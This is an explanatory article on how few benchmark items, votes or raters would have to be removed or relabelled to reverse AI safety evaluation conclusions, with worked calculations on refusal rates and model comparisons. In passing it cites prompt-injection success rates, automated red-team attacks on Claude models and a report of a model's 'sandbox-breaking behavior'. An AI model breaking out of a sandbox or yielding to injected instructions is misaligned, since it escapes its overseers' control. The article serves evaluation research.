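# How Fragile AI Safety Evaluation Conclusions Are to Removing a Few Items or Raters

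## What it means for a safety result to depend on a few data points

An AI safety evaluation tests how a model behaves when someone asks it for something dangerous, tries to mislead it or gives it room to cause harm. The evaluator condenses hundreds or thousands of small judgements into a short statement, such as that model A refuses harmful requests more often than model B, or that model C is among the five safest. Developers cite these results in the system cards they publish with new models, and auditors use them when they advise on deployment. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) that regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act increasingly draw on them too.

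Some of these statements would hold even if a large part of the data were removed, while others would reverse if a handful of well-chosen judgements were. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) presents a general way to tell which are which. The paper had economics in mind, but researchers have since applied the idea to genetics and, in work that Broderick co-wrote, to rankings of language models.

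### From prompts to a headline

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, describes how a safety benchmark usually works. An evaluator sends a fixed list of harmful requests to the model under test and stores the responses. A judge, typically a second language model with written instructions, labels each response harmful or safe. The main result is the share of responses labelled harmful. Each request is an *item*, and each human or automated labeller is a *rater*.

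Safety benchmarks differ in size and in how they score responses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight benchmarks with between 200 and 1,318 usable items each, and their judges range from a simple search for set phrases to specially trained language models. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard audited in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), uses more steps. Two language models score each response on a five-point rubric, and the average of the two is the item's score. HELM Safety then averages the item scores within each dataset and takes a normalised mean over five datasets. A reader cannot tell from that final score how many items account for a difference between two models.

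Take two models, A and B, that each answer the same 400 harmful prompts. That is the size of HarmBench, a widely used collection of requests on subjects from cybercrime to copyright. The judge finds 40 harmful responses from A (10%) and 31 from B (7.75%), and the headline is that B is safer. The counts are invented, but the rates sit close to a real pair: under one wording of the judge's instructions, Zhang measured 10.1% for Claude Sonnet 4-6 and 7.8% for Kimi K2.5 on HarmBench. Suppose the verdicts on A and B, prompt by prompt, fall out like this:

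| | B harmful | B safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A harmful** | 18 | 22 |
| **A safe** | 13 | 347 |

Only 35 of the 400 prompts distinguish the two models. Real benchmarks are often similar. Rivera and colleagues report that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, many of the items in their collection. Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 92% and 94% in three of the HELM Safety datasets. So a comparison between two well-behaved models can depend on a small part of a large benchmark.

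### Writing the claim so that it can reverse

"B is safer than A" is too loose to test, so the *conclusion* here means the headline claim written as a quantity whose sign, or side of a threshold, decides whether the claim holds. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), a study of gene-activity data, uses a statistic that has one sign on the full data and the other exactly when the claim fails. The same approach applies directly to safety results. Most headline safety claims fit one of four forms.

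- A difference. A's harmful rate minus B's is +2.25 percentage points, and B stays "safer" as long as the number is positive.
- A rate against a threshold. "B produces harmful responses less than 10% of the time" holds while 10% minus B's rate is positive.
- Membership of the top *k*. The claim fails as soon as one model inside the group falls below one outside it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use this fact to break a top-*k* claim into a series of two-model differences.
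- Statistical significance. Here the claim is that the gap is too large to put down to chance, and the quantity is the end of the confidence interval nearest zero. Broderick and colleagues list three changes an analyst might fear: the sign switches, the significance changes, or a significant result appears in the opposite direction.

A safety result can be robust to removing a few data points and still measure the wrong thing. A ranking of models by raw refusal rate, for example, could be robust without showing which models refuse the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), an evaluation built on biological research prompts, found that Grok 4.20 refused roughly half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but did better on a measure of whether a model refuses the right requests.

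A *drop test* checks whether removing a small, deliberately chosen part of the data reverses the conclusion. The vector w gives each of the N data points a weight of 1 if it is kept and 0 if it is removed. The quantity φ(w) is computed with those weights, and its sign determines the conclusion; φ(w) is positive on the full data. The *drop count* is the smallest number of points whose removal makes φ(w) negative. The *drop fraction*, which Broderick and colleagues call the Perturbation-Inducing Proportion, is the drop count divided by N.

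In the running example, removing a prompt on which only A failed lowers A's count of harmful responses by one and leaves B's unchanged. Nine such removals produce a tie at 31 each. The tenth leaves A with 30 harmful responses out of 390 and B with 31, so A now looks safer. No single removal can change the gap by more than one, so the drop count is 10 and the drop fraction is 2.5%. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, counts a tie as a failure of the claim, which would make the drop count nine, whereas Huang and colleagues require the order to switch.

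When a result compares two rates, the drop count can be calculated directly from the table. In most leaderboards, each data point affects every model's score, so researchers have to use an approximation to search for a set of data points whose removal reverses the conclusion. If the conclusion does reverse when they recompute the result without that set, the set's size is an upper bound on the drop count, since a smaller set may exist.

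There is no agreed threshold below which a drop fraction is worrying. Huang and colleagues single out the rankings that hold up when 1% of the votes are removed. Oh removes whole datasets and uses a 20% threshold from robust statistics. A coarse threshold is hard to avoid in that setting, because removing one dataset from a leaderboard of eight removes 12.5% of them. The running example passes the 1% threshold, though ten prompts is not many.

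### What the test removes

Each unit of removal stands for a different worry.

Removing an **item** removes every model's response to one prompt. The concern is that the prompt may be faulty because it is ambiguous, harmless on a second look, or hard to judge consistently. Copyright requests in HarmBench, for example, are hard to judge consistently. When Zhang reworded the judge's instructions without changing the definition of harm, the share of copyright responses judged harmful changed by as much as 39.6 percentage points, perhaps because people can disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful.

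Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models using **votes**, each of which is one rater's choice between two models' responses to the same prompt. In *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, Broderick told MIT News that in some of the most influential votes, the user had picked the response that looked clearly worse. The user may have clicked the wrong button, lost attention or not known which response was better.

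Removing a **rater** removes all the ratings from one person or automated judge. The concern is that one rater's unusual standards could decide the result, though those standards may not be wrong. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, one of whom described clinical psychiatrists struggling to agree on what counts as harm in their own field. Some of the developers treated such disagreement as a defect to train away, while others saw it as an accurate picture of a contested subject. On the second view, a conclusion that depends on one rater shows whose standards decided the result and may not involve any error.

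A **scenario** is a setting shared by several data points, such as one simulated office in which an AI agent performs a dozen tasks, or one patient's story that runs through a long conversation. If the setting is unrepresentative, so are all of its data points, and removing them one at a time would understate the problem.

A drop fraction means little unless we know whether it counts labels, conversations or raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes the DICES 350 dataset, which contains 350 conversations with a language model. For each conversation, 123 people rated its safety, giving 43,050 labels in all. Dropping one label removes about 0.002% of the labels. Dropping one conversation removes 123 labels, and dropping one rater removes 350, or 0.8%, if each person rated every conversation. Finding that a result reverses would therefore mean very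 different things depending on whether one label, one conversation or one rater was dropped.

### Worst-case removal and other ways to disturb the data

Removing ten of the 400 prompts at random would take out, on average, about half a prompt on which only A failed and a third of a prompt on which only B failed, so the gap of nine would shrink to about 8.8. Removing ten prompts chosen for their effect reverses the gap. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports the same contrast in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. Up to 30 random changes barely moved the overall ranking, while 30 chosen by their estimated influence moved it visibly. A result can therefore look very steady under random resampling and still have a tiny drop count.

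Changing labels is a different operation. If the judge had swapped its two verdicts on just five of the prompts where only A failed, A would have 35 harmful responses and B 36. Each swap does the work of two removals, since it takes a point from one side and gives it to the other. Adding data differs again: ten new prompts on which only B fails would also put A ahead. On the Arena votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the top model with five removals, three reversed votes or nine additions. (Huang and colleagues' search, on a file of the same size, needed only two removals. The teams may have handled ties differently, but it's also a fair illustration of why a search gives only an upper bound.)

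Sometimes many labels change at once, even though no item is removed. Under Zhang's second wording of the same type of judge instruction, Claude Sonnet 4-6 was at 8.3% and Kimi K2.5 at 8.9%, the reverse of their order under the first wording. A drop test on either set of verdicts would miss this because it keeps the judge's wording fixed.

Reports that mix these operations are hard to read, and some researchers keep them separate. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of how benchmark design has changed, gives one set of bounds assuming up to 5% of its labels are wrong and another assuming up to 5% of its records don't belong. It notes that the second set doesn't account for papers the survey missed. Removing items for a stated reason is a different operation. *TAF-MED* (2026), an evaluation of medical safety refusals, reran its results without four responses that had hit a length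 limit, and the ranking held. This shows that truncation didn't affect the ranking, but it doesn't test whether removing the four most damaging responses would.

### Why remove data that nobody proposes to discard

It makes sense to remove the ten prompts in the example even if they are good ones, because the 400 prompts stand in for the requests the models will receive in use, and nobody draws safety prompts at random from future traffic. The makers of HarmEval, one of five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell examined, filtered prompts with an older toxicity classifier, which favoured crude wording over clear cases. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 prompts concern copyright, which a hospital's assistant will hardly ever be asked about. If many of the 22 prompts on which only A failed are about copyright, A may well be the safer model for the hospital.

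Broderick and colleagues argue that a study's data always differ somewhat from the population a decision concerns. Some data are always missing, seldom at random, and errors enter during collection and processing. Even a perfect sample describes the population studied, while the decision concerns a later or different one. In their example, a policy appears to raise household consumption, but appears to lower it once the analyst drops 0.1% of the sample. It would then be hard to argue that the policy would raise consumption in even a slightly different population. The abstract of a 2026 ICML keynote, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, applies the same reasoning to model rankings. It says people are comfortable generalising from a slightly inaccurate sample if the inaccuracy has only a slight effect on the conclusion, which is the condition the drop test checks.

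A drop fraction measures how small a shift in the mix of cases could undo a claim, not the probability that the claim is wrong. Real traffic will differ from a benchmark in many ways, but it would be bad luck if it differed in exactly the way that does the most damage. How much a small drop fraction matters depends on whether the influential points have something in common. Ten copyright prompts could easily disappear together, which is unlikely for ten unrelated oddities. Broderick and colleagues recommend reading fragile results as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them.

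The reverse inference is even weaker, because a drop test can only remove data and so cannot simulate a kind of request that the benchmark never included. Li and colleagues point to hate speech, whose forms and targets shift faster than fixed datasets can follow.

### Which safety claims researchers have tested

Published worst-case drop tests have covered almost no safety evaluations. Huang and colleagues tested Chatbot Arena, related platforms for search, vision and web design, and MT-bench, a smaller collection of comparisons on carefully written questions. Oyarhoseini and colleagues worked on largely the same sources. In these comparisons, voters choose the response they like better, which may have little to do with harm. Oh removed datasets from ten public leaderboards for language, vision, speech and forecasting, none of them about safety. On one of these, a general-knowledge test,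 removing a fifth of the subjects or fewer was enough to undo 35% of the comparisons among the top 20 models.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a worst-case drop test of a refusal rate, a ranking by harmfulness, a safety evaluation of AI agents or a comparison between reward models (models trained to score responses as people would).

Two 2026 papers tested targeted removal on general capability benchmarks. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* kept the half of each benchmark's items that least favoured particular model families. Closely matched models changed places more often than under comparable random selections, and did so consistently on four of the five benchmarks. Because half the items were removed, this result is not evidence about removing a small fraction. *There Is No Neutral Harness* removed the items whose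 results flip when the testing software's settings change, and found that neighbouring models were tied on the rest.

The closest evidence from safety evaluations comes from studies that swapped parts of the evaluation. Khan and Hadfield-Menell combined the prompts of each of five safety benchmarks with the scoring methods of the other four, across 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, while a finance model in the middle moved across nine rank positions. Zhang found that rewording the judge instructions also left the extremes stable and shifted the middle. Both results suggest that the gaps between mid-ranked models are small, so one would expect low drop counts there. But neither study removed a worst-case set, so this expectation remains untested. *TAF-MED* resampled its scenarios at random 5,000 times, and 26 of 28 model pairs kept their order in at least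 95% of the resamples. This suggests that most of the pairwise orderings are robust to chance variation in the scenarios, but it doesn't test the removal of a worst-case set.

For reward models, the closest work is *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), which estimates how much each training example affects a reward model in order to filter out noisy human preferences. It does not test whether removing a few examples would reverse a comparison between two such models.

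## Counting how many items would reverse a refusal rate or a two-model comparison

Finding the drop count in the example of the 400 harmful prompts took only a table and a subtraction. The same counting works whenever two models answer the same items and a judge gives each response one of two verdicts, such as safe or harmful.

Call the model with the better score the leader and the other one the rival. Let n₁₀ be the number of items on which only the leader gave a safe response, and n₀₁ the number on which only the rival did. On all other items the two models got the same verdict, so the leader's advantage over N items is

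gap = (n₁₀ − n₀₁) / N

Removing an item shortens the list equally for both models, so the order of the two rates depends only on the sign of n₁₀ − n₀₁. Removing an item on which the models got the same verdict leaves that difference alone, and removing one that only the rival passed makes it larger. Removing one that only the leader passed makes it smaller by exactly one, so the fastest route to a reversal is to remove nothing else. After n₁₀ − n₀₁ removals the models tie, and the next one puts the rival ahead:

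drop count = n₁₀ − n₀₁ + 1

drop fraction = gap + 1/N

For the 400 prompts this gives 22 − 13 + 1 = 10, as before.

The second formula doesn't use n₁₀ or n₀₁, so anyone with two published rates and N can calculate the drop count without item-level data. The formula applies only if the rival beat the leader on at least one item. If n₀₁ is zero, removing every item that favours the leader produces a tie, and no removal can put the rival ahead.

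For this simple kind of result, then, the drop fraction is little more than the gap in another form. Removing the 2% of items that most favor the leader, plus one more, always reverses a two-point lead on a yes/no benchmark, however carefully the benchmark was built (again assuming that n₀₁ isn't zero). The drop test is more informative when items carry unequal weight or when the claim concerns a limit, as discussed below.

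### The same z, a tenth of the drop fraction

Published rates don't settle whether a gap is statistically significant, because that depends on how often the two models got different verdicts. Suppose they were really equally safe. Each of the n₁₀ + n₀₁ items that separate them would then be like a coin toss, as likely to favour one model as the other. The difference n₁₀ − n₀₁ would average zero, with a standard deviation of √(n₁₀ + n₀₁). Dividing the observed difference by that standard deviation gives

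z = (n₁₀ − n₀₁) / √(n₁₀ + n₀₁)

and by convention a z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. Here are two invented evaluations in which the models differ on 6% of the items:

| N | n₁₀ | n₀₁ | Gap | z | Drop count | Drop fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10 | 2% | 1.83 | 11 | 2.2% |
| 50,000 | 1,550 | 1,450 | 0.2% | 1.83 | 101 | 0.2% |

Both results have the same z, just short of significance, but the larger evaluation reverses after losing a tenth as large a share of its data. It has a hundred times as many items, which makes the standard deviation of the difference only ten times as large. A lead of 100 items therefore produces the same z as a lead of 10 in the smaller evaluation, though it is a tenth as large a share of the total. Large evaluations can detect very small differences, and a very small difference always has a very small drop fraction.

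The safety literature contains an example close to the larger case. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on up to 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three scaffolds, meaning software that wraps a model in extra steps. ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, lowered the share of safe responses from 75.9% to 75.1%, a statistically significant fall. The paper also reports this as a "number needed to harm" of 133, or one extra unsafe response for every 133 queries. That number is the reciprocal of the gap, so 1/133 is almost exactly the drop fraction. Each condition had about 15,000 combinations of model and item, so removing roughly 114 of them, or under 0.8%, would reverse the sign of the effect.

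Another scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and merges the answers. Its number needed to harm was 14, so the drop fraction was just above 7%.

Gringras left out whole models rather than running a worst-case removal. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the ReAct effect shrank from −0.8 to −0.4 points and was no longer significant, and leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 instead had much the same result. Without Opus, the map-reduce effect was still −5.6 points and highly significant. The ReAct effect, which had the small drop fraction, was therefore also the one that lost significance under this cruder kind of removal. Gringras had already judged it negligible in practice because it fell within a two-point margin set before the data came in.

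### Drop counts for published comparisons

The figures in this section are calculated from published rates rather than taken from published drop tests. Several use rates from the system card Anthropic published in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

One of the card's tests gives a model tools for operating a computer and 112 malicious tasks, such as unauthorised data collection. Claude Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, which correspond to 105 and 96 tasks. Opus 5 leads by nine, so the drop count is 10, or 8.9% of the tasks. (Opus 5's figure averages runs with and without extended thinking, so some tasks may count for only half. In that case a reversal could take up to 16 removals, the number of tasks that Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse.)

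The rates alone don't determine whether that lead is statistically significant. If the two models never failed on the same task, they differ on 23 tasks and z is 1.88. If Mythos 5.1 also failed on every task that Opus 5 did, they differ on only nine and z is 3. Both calculations treat Opus 5's average as a single run. In the second case, n₀₁ is zero, so removing tasks could produce a tie but not a reversal.

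A coding test in the same card needs a small extension of the method. Anthropic ran each of 61 malicious prompts ten times, so each prompt has a score from 0 to 10 refusals instead of a single verdict. Someone with those scores can still count exactly by taking the difference between the models on each prompt, sorting the prompts from most to least favourable to the leader, and removing them in that order until the running total exceeds the leader's overall advantage. The overall rates alone are enough to put bounds on the answer. Mythos 5's 90.7% matches 553 refusals out of 610, and Mythos 5.1's 90.3% matches 551. Removing a single prompt could reverse that lead of two if Mythos 5 refused the prompt at least three more times than Mythos 5.1 did. At most, it would take three prompts. Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 41 refusals, and since one prompt can account for at most ten, reversing that lead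 takes at least five prompts.

| Leader and rival | Measure | Published rates | Items | Drop count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | Refusing malicious computer tasks | 93.75%, 85.71% | 112 | 10 to 16 (8.9% to 14.3%) |
| Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 | Refusing malicious coding prompts | 90.7%, 90.3% | 61, ten runs each | 1 to 3 (1.6% to 4.9%) |
| Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 | Refusing malicious coding prompts | 90.3%, 83.6% | 61, ten runs each | At least 5 (8.2%) |
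| Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | Harmless responses to harmful election prompts | 100%, 99.67% | 300 | No reversal possible; 1 removal ties |
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5 | Over-refusal of benign election prompts | 0%, 0.67% | 300 | No reversal possible; 2 removals tie |

The table's drop counts assume that the rival did better on enough items for a reversal to be possible. The election results show a drawback of this condition on n₀₁. Opus 5's lead comes from a single prompt, which is very weak evidence, but no removal can reverse it because Mythos 5.1 did not do better on any prompt. Oh's rule, which counts a tie as a failure of the claim, handles these cases better and gives drop counts of one and two.

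Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 as comparable on the coding test, so nobody has claimed a ranking that removing one prompt could reverse. A finding that two models are comparable can be overturned only once someone sets a margin for how much their rates may differ. On the computer tasks, the two models tied at 96 refusals each. With Gringras's margin of two points, and looking only at the observed rates, removing three tasks would be enough to make the models differ by more than the margin, provided that one of them refused at least three tasks that the other carried out.

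Larger benchmarks can have much smaller drop fractions. On Gringras's four benchmarks combined, without scaffolds, GPT-5.2 scored 73.4% and Mistral Large 2 scored 72.9%. That is a lead of about 13 items out of some 2,600, so removing about 14 (0.5%) would reverse it, give or take two for rounding. The count is also approximate because Gringras excluded some records, so the two models did not answer exactly the same items. However, a large benchmark does not always have a small drop fraction. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5. This measures a potentially dangerous ability, not refusal, but the arithmetic is the same, and reversing the order would take about 153 removals (8.4%).

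Multiplying each rate by N is a useful check on these calculations, because the result should be close to a whole number. Claude Sonnet 5's rate on the computer-use test is 84.68%, which would be 94.84 of 112 tasks. Averaging two runs would not explain the fraction. A count of 94 out of 111 would fit, perhaps because a task failed to run. If so, the models were not tested on quite the same tasks, and the formula is only approximate.

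Evaluation reports often omit N. Anthropic gives overall rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for Opus 5, with error margins but no number of prompts. If the overall rate is a plain average over prompts, the drop fraction is 1.67% plus 1/N, so a reader can work out the approximate share but not the count. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, according to the card. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then offer detail meant to reduce harm, and the deliberately strict grading marked many of those responses as failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next release, also attributes that model's slightly lower rate of harmless responses mainly to requests about illegal drugs. Most of the influential items could therefore plausibly be absent from a deployment where nobody asks about drugs.

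### When the score is an average over categories

Many safety scores, including HELM Safety's, are averages of averages. Weighting each average equally stops the largest dataset from dominating, but gives an item in a small category more influence than an item in a large one.

Suppose category *k* has N_k items and weight w_k, which is 1/K if all K categories count equally. Let g_k be the leader's net advantage in that category, meaning n₁₀ − n₀₁ counted there alone. The overall gap is the sum of w_k · g_k/N_k over the categories. Removing an item that only the leader passed turns g_k/N_k into (g_k − 1)/(N_k − 1), which lowers the overall gap by

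w_k · (1 − g_k/N_k) / (N_k − 1)

When the models are close within the category, this is roughly w_k/N_k, so the most influential items are in the categories with the highest weight per item.

The way a score is averaged can greatly change the drop count. Suppose an invented benchmark has 2,000 items, with four categories of 490 and one of 40, and one model leads another by one percentage point. If the score is a plain average over all items, that lead is 20 items and the drop count is 21. If the score averages the five categories equally, and the two models are level in the small one, removing two items there can be enough. The gap in that category goes from zero to −2/38, or −5.3 points, which lowers the overall lead by a fifth of that, slightly more than one point. With the same model responses, the drop fraction falls from just over 1% to 0.1%.

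The effect is milder when the categories are of similar size. The benchmarks in Gringras's study had 800, 817, 500 and 500 items, and the pooled rates weighted each benchmark by its size. Under equal weighting, an item from a 500-item benchmark would count 1.6 times as much as one from the 800-item benchmark. A half-point lead that takes 14 removals to reverse in the pooled score would take only 10 under equal weighting, if all ten came from a 500-item benchmark where the two models were tied.

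An exact count has to allow for one complication. Items on which the models got the same verdict no longer drop out of the calculation, because removing them shrinks N_k and so magnifies whatever gap that category has. This helps the rival in categories where the leader is behind. If a_k is the number of removed items that only the leader passed, and c_k the number of removed items with the same verdict for both models, the claim reverses when

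the sum over *k* of w_k · (g_k − a_k) / (N_k − a_k − c_k) is negative.

The drop count is the smallest sum of all the a_k and c_k that achieves this without emptying a category. Only the counts matter, so a short program can try the combinations. The program needs n₁₀ and n₀₁ for each category, which system cards rarely include.

### A rate against a limit

Claims about a single model usually compare its violation rate with a limit. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 items and a model passes if its violation rate is at most 2%.

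On a 1,000-item test with a 2% limit on violations, a model with 30 violations has a rate of 3% and fails. Removing ten of those violations lowers the rate to 20/990, or 2.02%, which is still too high. Removing an eleventh lowers it to 19/989, or 1.92%, and the model passes. For a failing model with V violations on N items and a limit L, the number of violations to remove is the smallest whole number that is at least (V − LN)/(1 − L).

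A model with 10 violations in 1,000 items has a rate of 1% and passes a 2% limit. Removing violations would only lower the rate, so an adversary who wants the model to fail has to remove safe responses. After 500 removals the rate is 10/500, exactly 2%, and the model still passes, so reversing the verdict takes 501. In general, it takes more than N − V/L removals, where N is the number of items, V is the number of violations and L is the limit. Relabeling only 11 safe responses as violations would also reverse the verdict, because it brings the total to 21, or 2.1%.

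| Verdict | Removals needed | Label changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, 30 violations in 1,000 | 11 | 10 |
| Pass, 10 violations in 1,000 | 501 | 11 |

In the table, a removal test makes the pass look about 45 times as robust as the fail, although each rate is one percentage point from the limit. This difference arises entirely because violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, removing a violation moves the rate 99 times as far as removing a safe response. Any model with few recorded violations will therefore pass a removal test easily, even if its judge missed most of the harm. Because a removal test alone cannot establish that a model is safe, anyone defending a "safe" verdict should also report how many label changes would overturn it and give a rough estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

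Harm labels can be wrong, or at least disputed, far more often than 11 times in 1,000. In the pilot for a multilingual evaluation, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), replacing one automated judge with another raised the unsafe compliance rate on Gemini's responses from 6.4% to 17.4%. Under a hypothetical 10% limit, the model would have passed with the first judge and failed with the second. Reversing the first judge's pass by removing responses would have required discarding more than 36% of them.

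The two judges agreed much better on whether the model had refused. Their refusal labels matched on 97.9% of 2,376 responses, and the disagreements went 25 one way and 24 the other, so they almost cancelled out in the overall rate. The effect of label errors on a rate depends as much on their net direction as on their number. Changing the judge also affected the difference in unsafe compliance between two experimental conditions less than it affected the rates themselves, with the difference falling only from 11.5 to 9.9 points. This is some reason to trust a claim that one model is safer than another more than a claim that either is below a limit, although the comparison here was between conditions, not models.

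Contested labels also tend to involve similar kinds of responses. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how models balance refusing and helping, found that evaluators disagreed mostly over responses with partial disclaimers, indirect assistance or a safety warning at the start. A change in how strictly a judge treats warnings could alter all of those labels together, so eleven label changes in 1,000 are plausible. In Gringras's study, replacing the language-model judge with a keyword rule for detecting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

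The formula for limits also covers comparisons between two groups of results that come from different items, if one group's rate is used as the limit for the other. Anthropic's card gives an example from a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Safety classifiers sent some of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs sent to the older model (0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself (0.07%). Removing one successful attack on Fable 5.1 leaves 3 in 5,470, or 0.055%, which reverses the order. Anthropic rightly calls the two rates comparable, since their order depends on one run in about 7,000.

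### When there are no failures

If a model has no violations, removing items leaves its rate at zero, so no drop test can reverse a claim that it is below a limit or safer than another model. This is true whether the evaluation has ten items or ten thousand, so the drop test cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

A confidence bound does. If the model's true violation rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in N items is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

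upper bound ≈ 3/N

Fable 5.1 refused none of the 300 benign election prompts, which is compatible with a true over-refusal rate of up to about 1%. Opus 5's perfect score on the 300 harmful prompts is likewise compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. An evaluation with no violations needs about 150 items to support a 2% limit at this level of confidence.

The N in this formula has to count independent items. In one coding test, Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker against Claude models, and Anthropic reports that none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Dividing 3 by 2,826 gives a bound of 0.11%. But the attacker made 200 attempts at each of only 40 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are similar. If the scenarios are the independent units, the bound is 3/40, or 7.5%, at best. Even that bound holds only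 if the scenarios resemble what the model will face in use.

The bound also assumes that the evaluation would have registered any violation that occurred. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of prompts disguised by encoding, gives reasons to doubt this in general. It warns that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default", and that such a result prompts nobody to look for the bug. The study's own pipeline had several bugs. Its refusal judge counted responses that echoed the prompt as refusals, which would make a confused model look cautious. A second judge, meant to detect successful attacks, wrongly gave a positive verdict on 61% to 70% of the responses to harmless prompts. The study therefore reports no attack-success rate.

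Its main remedy is to run harmless prompts in the same encoding and compare the refusal rate with the rate for similar prompts in plain text. If a model refuses 99% of harmless encoded requests but only 10% of plain ones, it has a serious problem. If it refuses 95% of the plain ones, the encoding has changed little. Evaluators can also test the judge on responses that people have agreed are harmful and count how many it flags. If it misses half of them, a true violation rate of 6/N would produce no recorded violations about as often as the formula assumes for 3/N, so the upper bound doubles.

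## Searching for the most influential data when exact counting is impossible

The simplest counts in the previous section worked because removing a given prompt changed the lead by the same amount regardless of which other prompts had already been removed. This is no longer true when the conclusion comes from a fitted statistical model. Suppose models A and B answered partly different prompts, and an evaluator fits a regression that predicts each response's harm score from the model that wrote it, the prompt's length and the prompt's language. The conclusion "B is safer than A" then depends on the coefficient for the model. Removing a prompt also shifts the estimated effects of length and language, which changes how much every other prompt contributes to that coefficient. The same happens with rankings built from pairwise votes.

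Checking every subset is impractical even for small datasets. There are about 1.05 billion ways to remove 4 points from 400, and Broderick and colleagues calculate that checking them all would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Faster computers only make slightly larger sets feasible. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) estimates that checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. Sets of 11 would take about four and a half years.

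A shortcut that always works is also unlikely. For linear regression, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) proved in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* that the worst-case running time of any exact method is the number of data points raised to a power that grows in proportion to the number of explanatory variables. Their proof assumes a standard conjecture about computational difficulty. So researchers mostly use an approximation to guess a damaging set, then check the guess.

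### AMIP step by step

Broderick and colleagues introduced the most widely applicable approximation, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP). It treats deleting a data point as gradually lowering its weight from 1 to 0, and measures how fast the conclusion changes as the weight begins to drop.

1. Take φ, the quantity whose sign decides the conclusion.
2. Fit the model once with every data point's weight, w_n, equal to 1.
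3. Differentiate φ with respect to each weight. The derivative is the point's influence score, ψ_n.
4. Sort the scores from largest to smallest and add them up from the top until the total exceeds φ. The number of points in that total is the estimated drop count.
5. Remove those points, fit the model again, and look at the sign of φ.

Step 4 relies on a straight-line approximation. If S is the set of removed points, then

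φ without S ≈ φ on the full data − the sum of ψ_n over S

For a model fitted by minimising a total loss, the influence score is

ψ_n = −cᵀ H⁻¹ g_n + D_n

θ is the list of fitted parameters, and g_n is the gradient of point n's loss with respect to θ, which measures how strongly that point pulls on the fit. These gradients sum to zero at the fitted values. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how tightly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. c is the vector of derivatives of φ with respect to θ, and the superscript T turns it into a row. D_n is the direct effect of the weight on φ, with θ held fixed. It is zero when φ is a coefficient, but not when φ includes a standard error, as it does for a claim of statistical significance.

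Automatic differentiation software can compute all of these terms from a single fit. The loss and φ must be smooth, which rules out medians and raw rank positions but allows most regressions.

We can check AMIP on the 400 prompts from the earlier sections, because the exact answer is known. There φ is the gap of 0.0225 between the two harmful rates, and each prompt on which only A failed has an influence score of (1 − 0.0225)/400, or 0.00244. Nine of these scores add up to 0.0220, just short of the gap, and ten add up to 0.0244, so AMIP correctly gives a drop count of 10. However, AMIP's estimate after nine removals still has A's rate 0.05 percentage points higher, when in fact the models tie, because the approximation ignores that removing prompts shortens the list.

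In ordinary linear regression, when φ is a coefficient, a point's influence score is the product of two factors. One is the point's residual, its vertical distance from the fitted line. The other is larger for points whose explanatory variables are unusual in the direction that matters for the coefficient. A point scores high only if both factors are fairly large, which is AMIP's main weakness.

### What a refit can and can't prove

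If φ is negative after the refit in step 5, removing the chosen points reverses the conclusion, even if the approximation used to choose them was crude. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. If φ stays positive, removing this set doesn't reverse the conclusion, but removing another set of the same size might. A successful search gives only an upper bound on the drop count, because a smaller set might also work.

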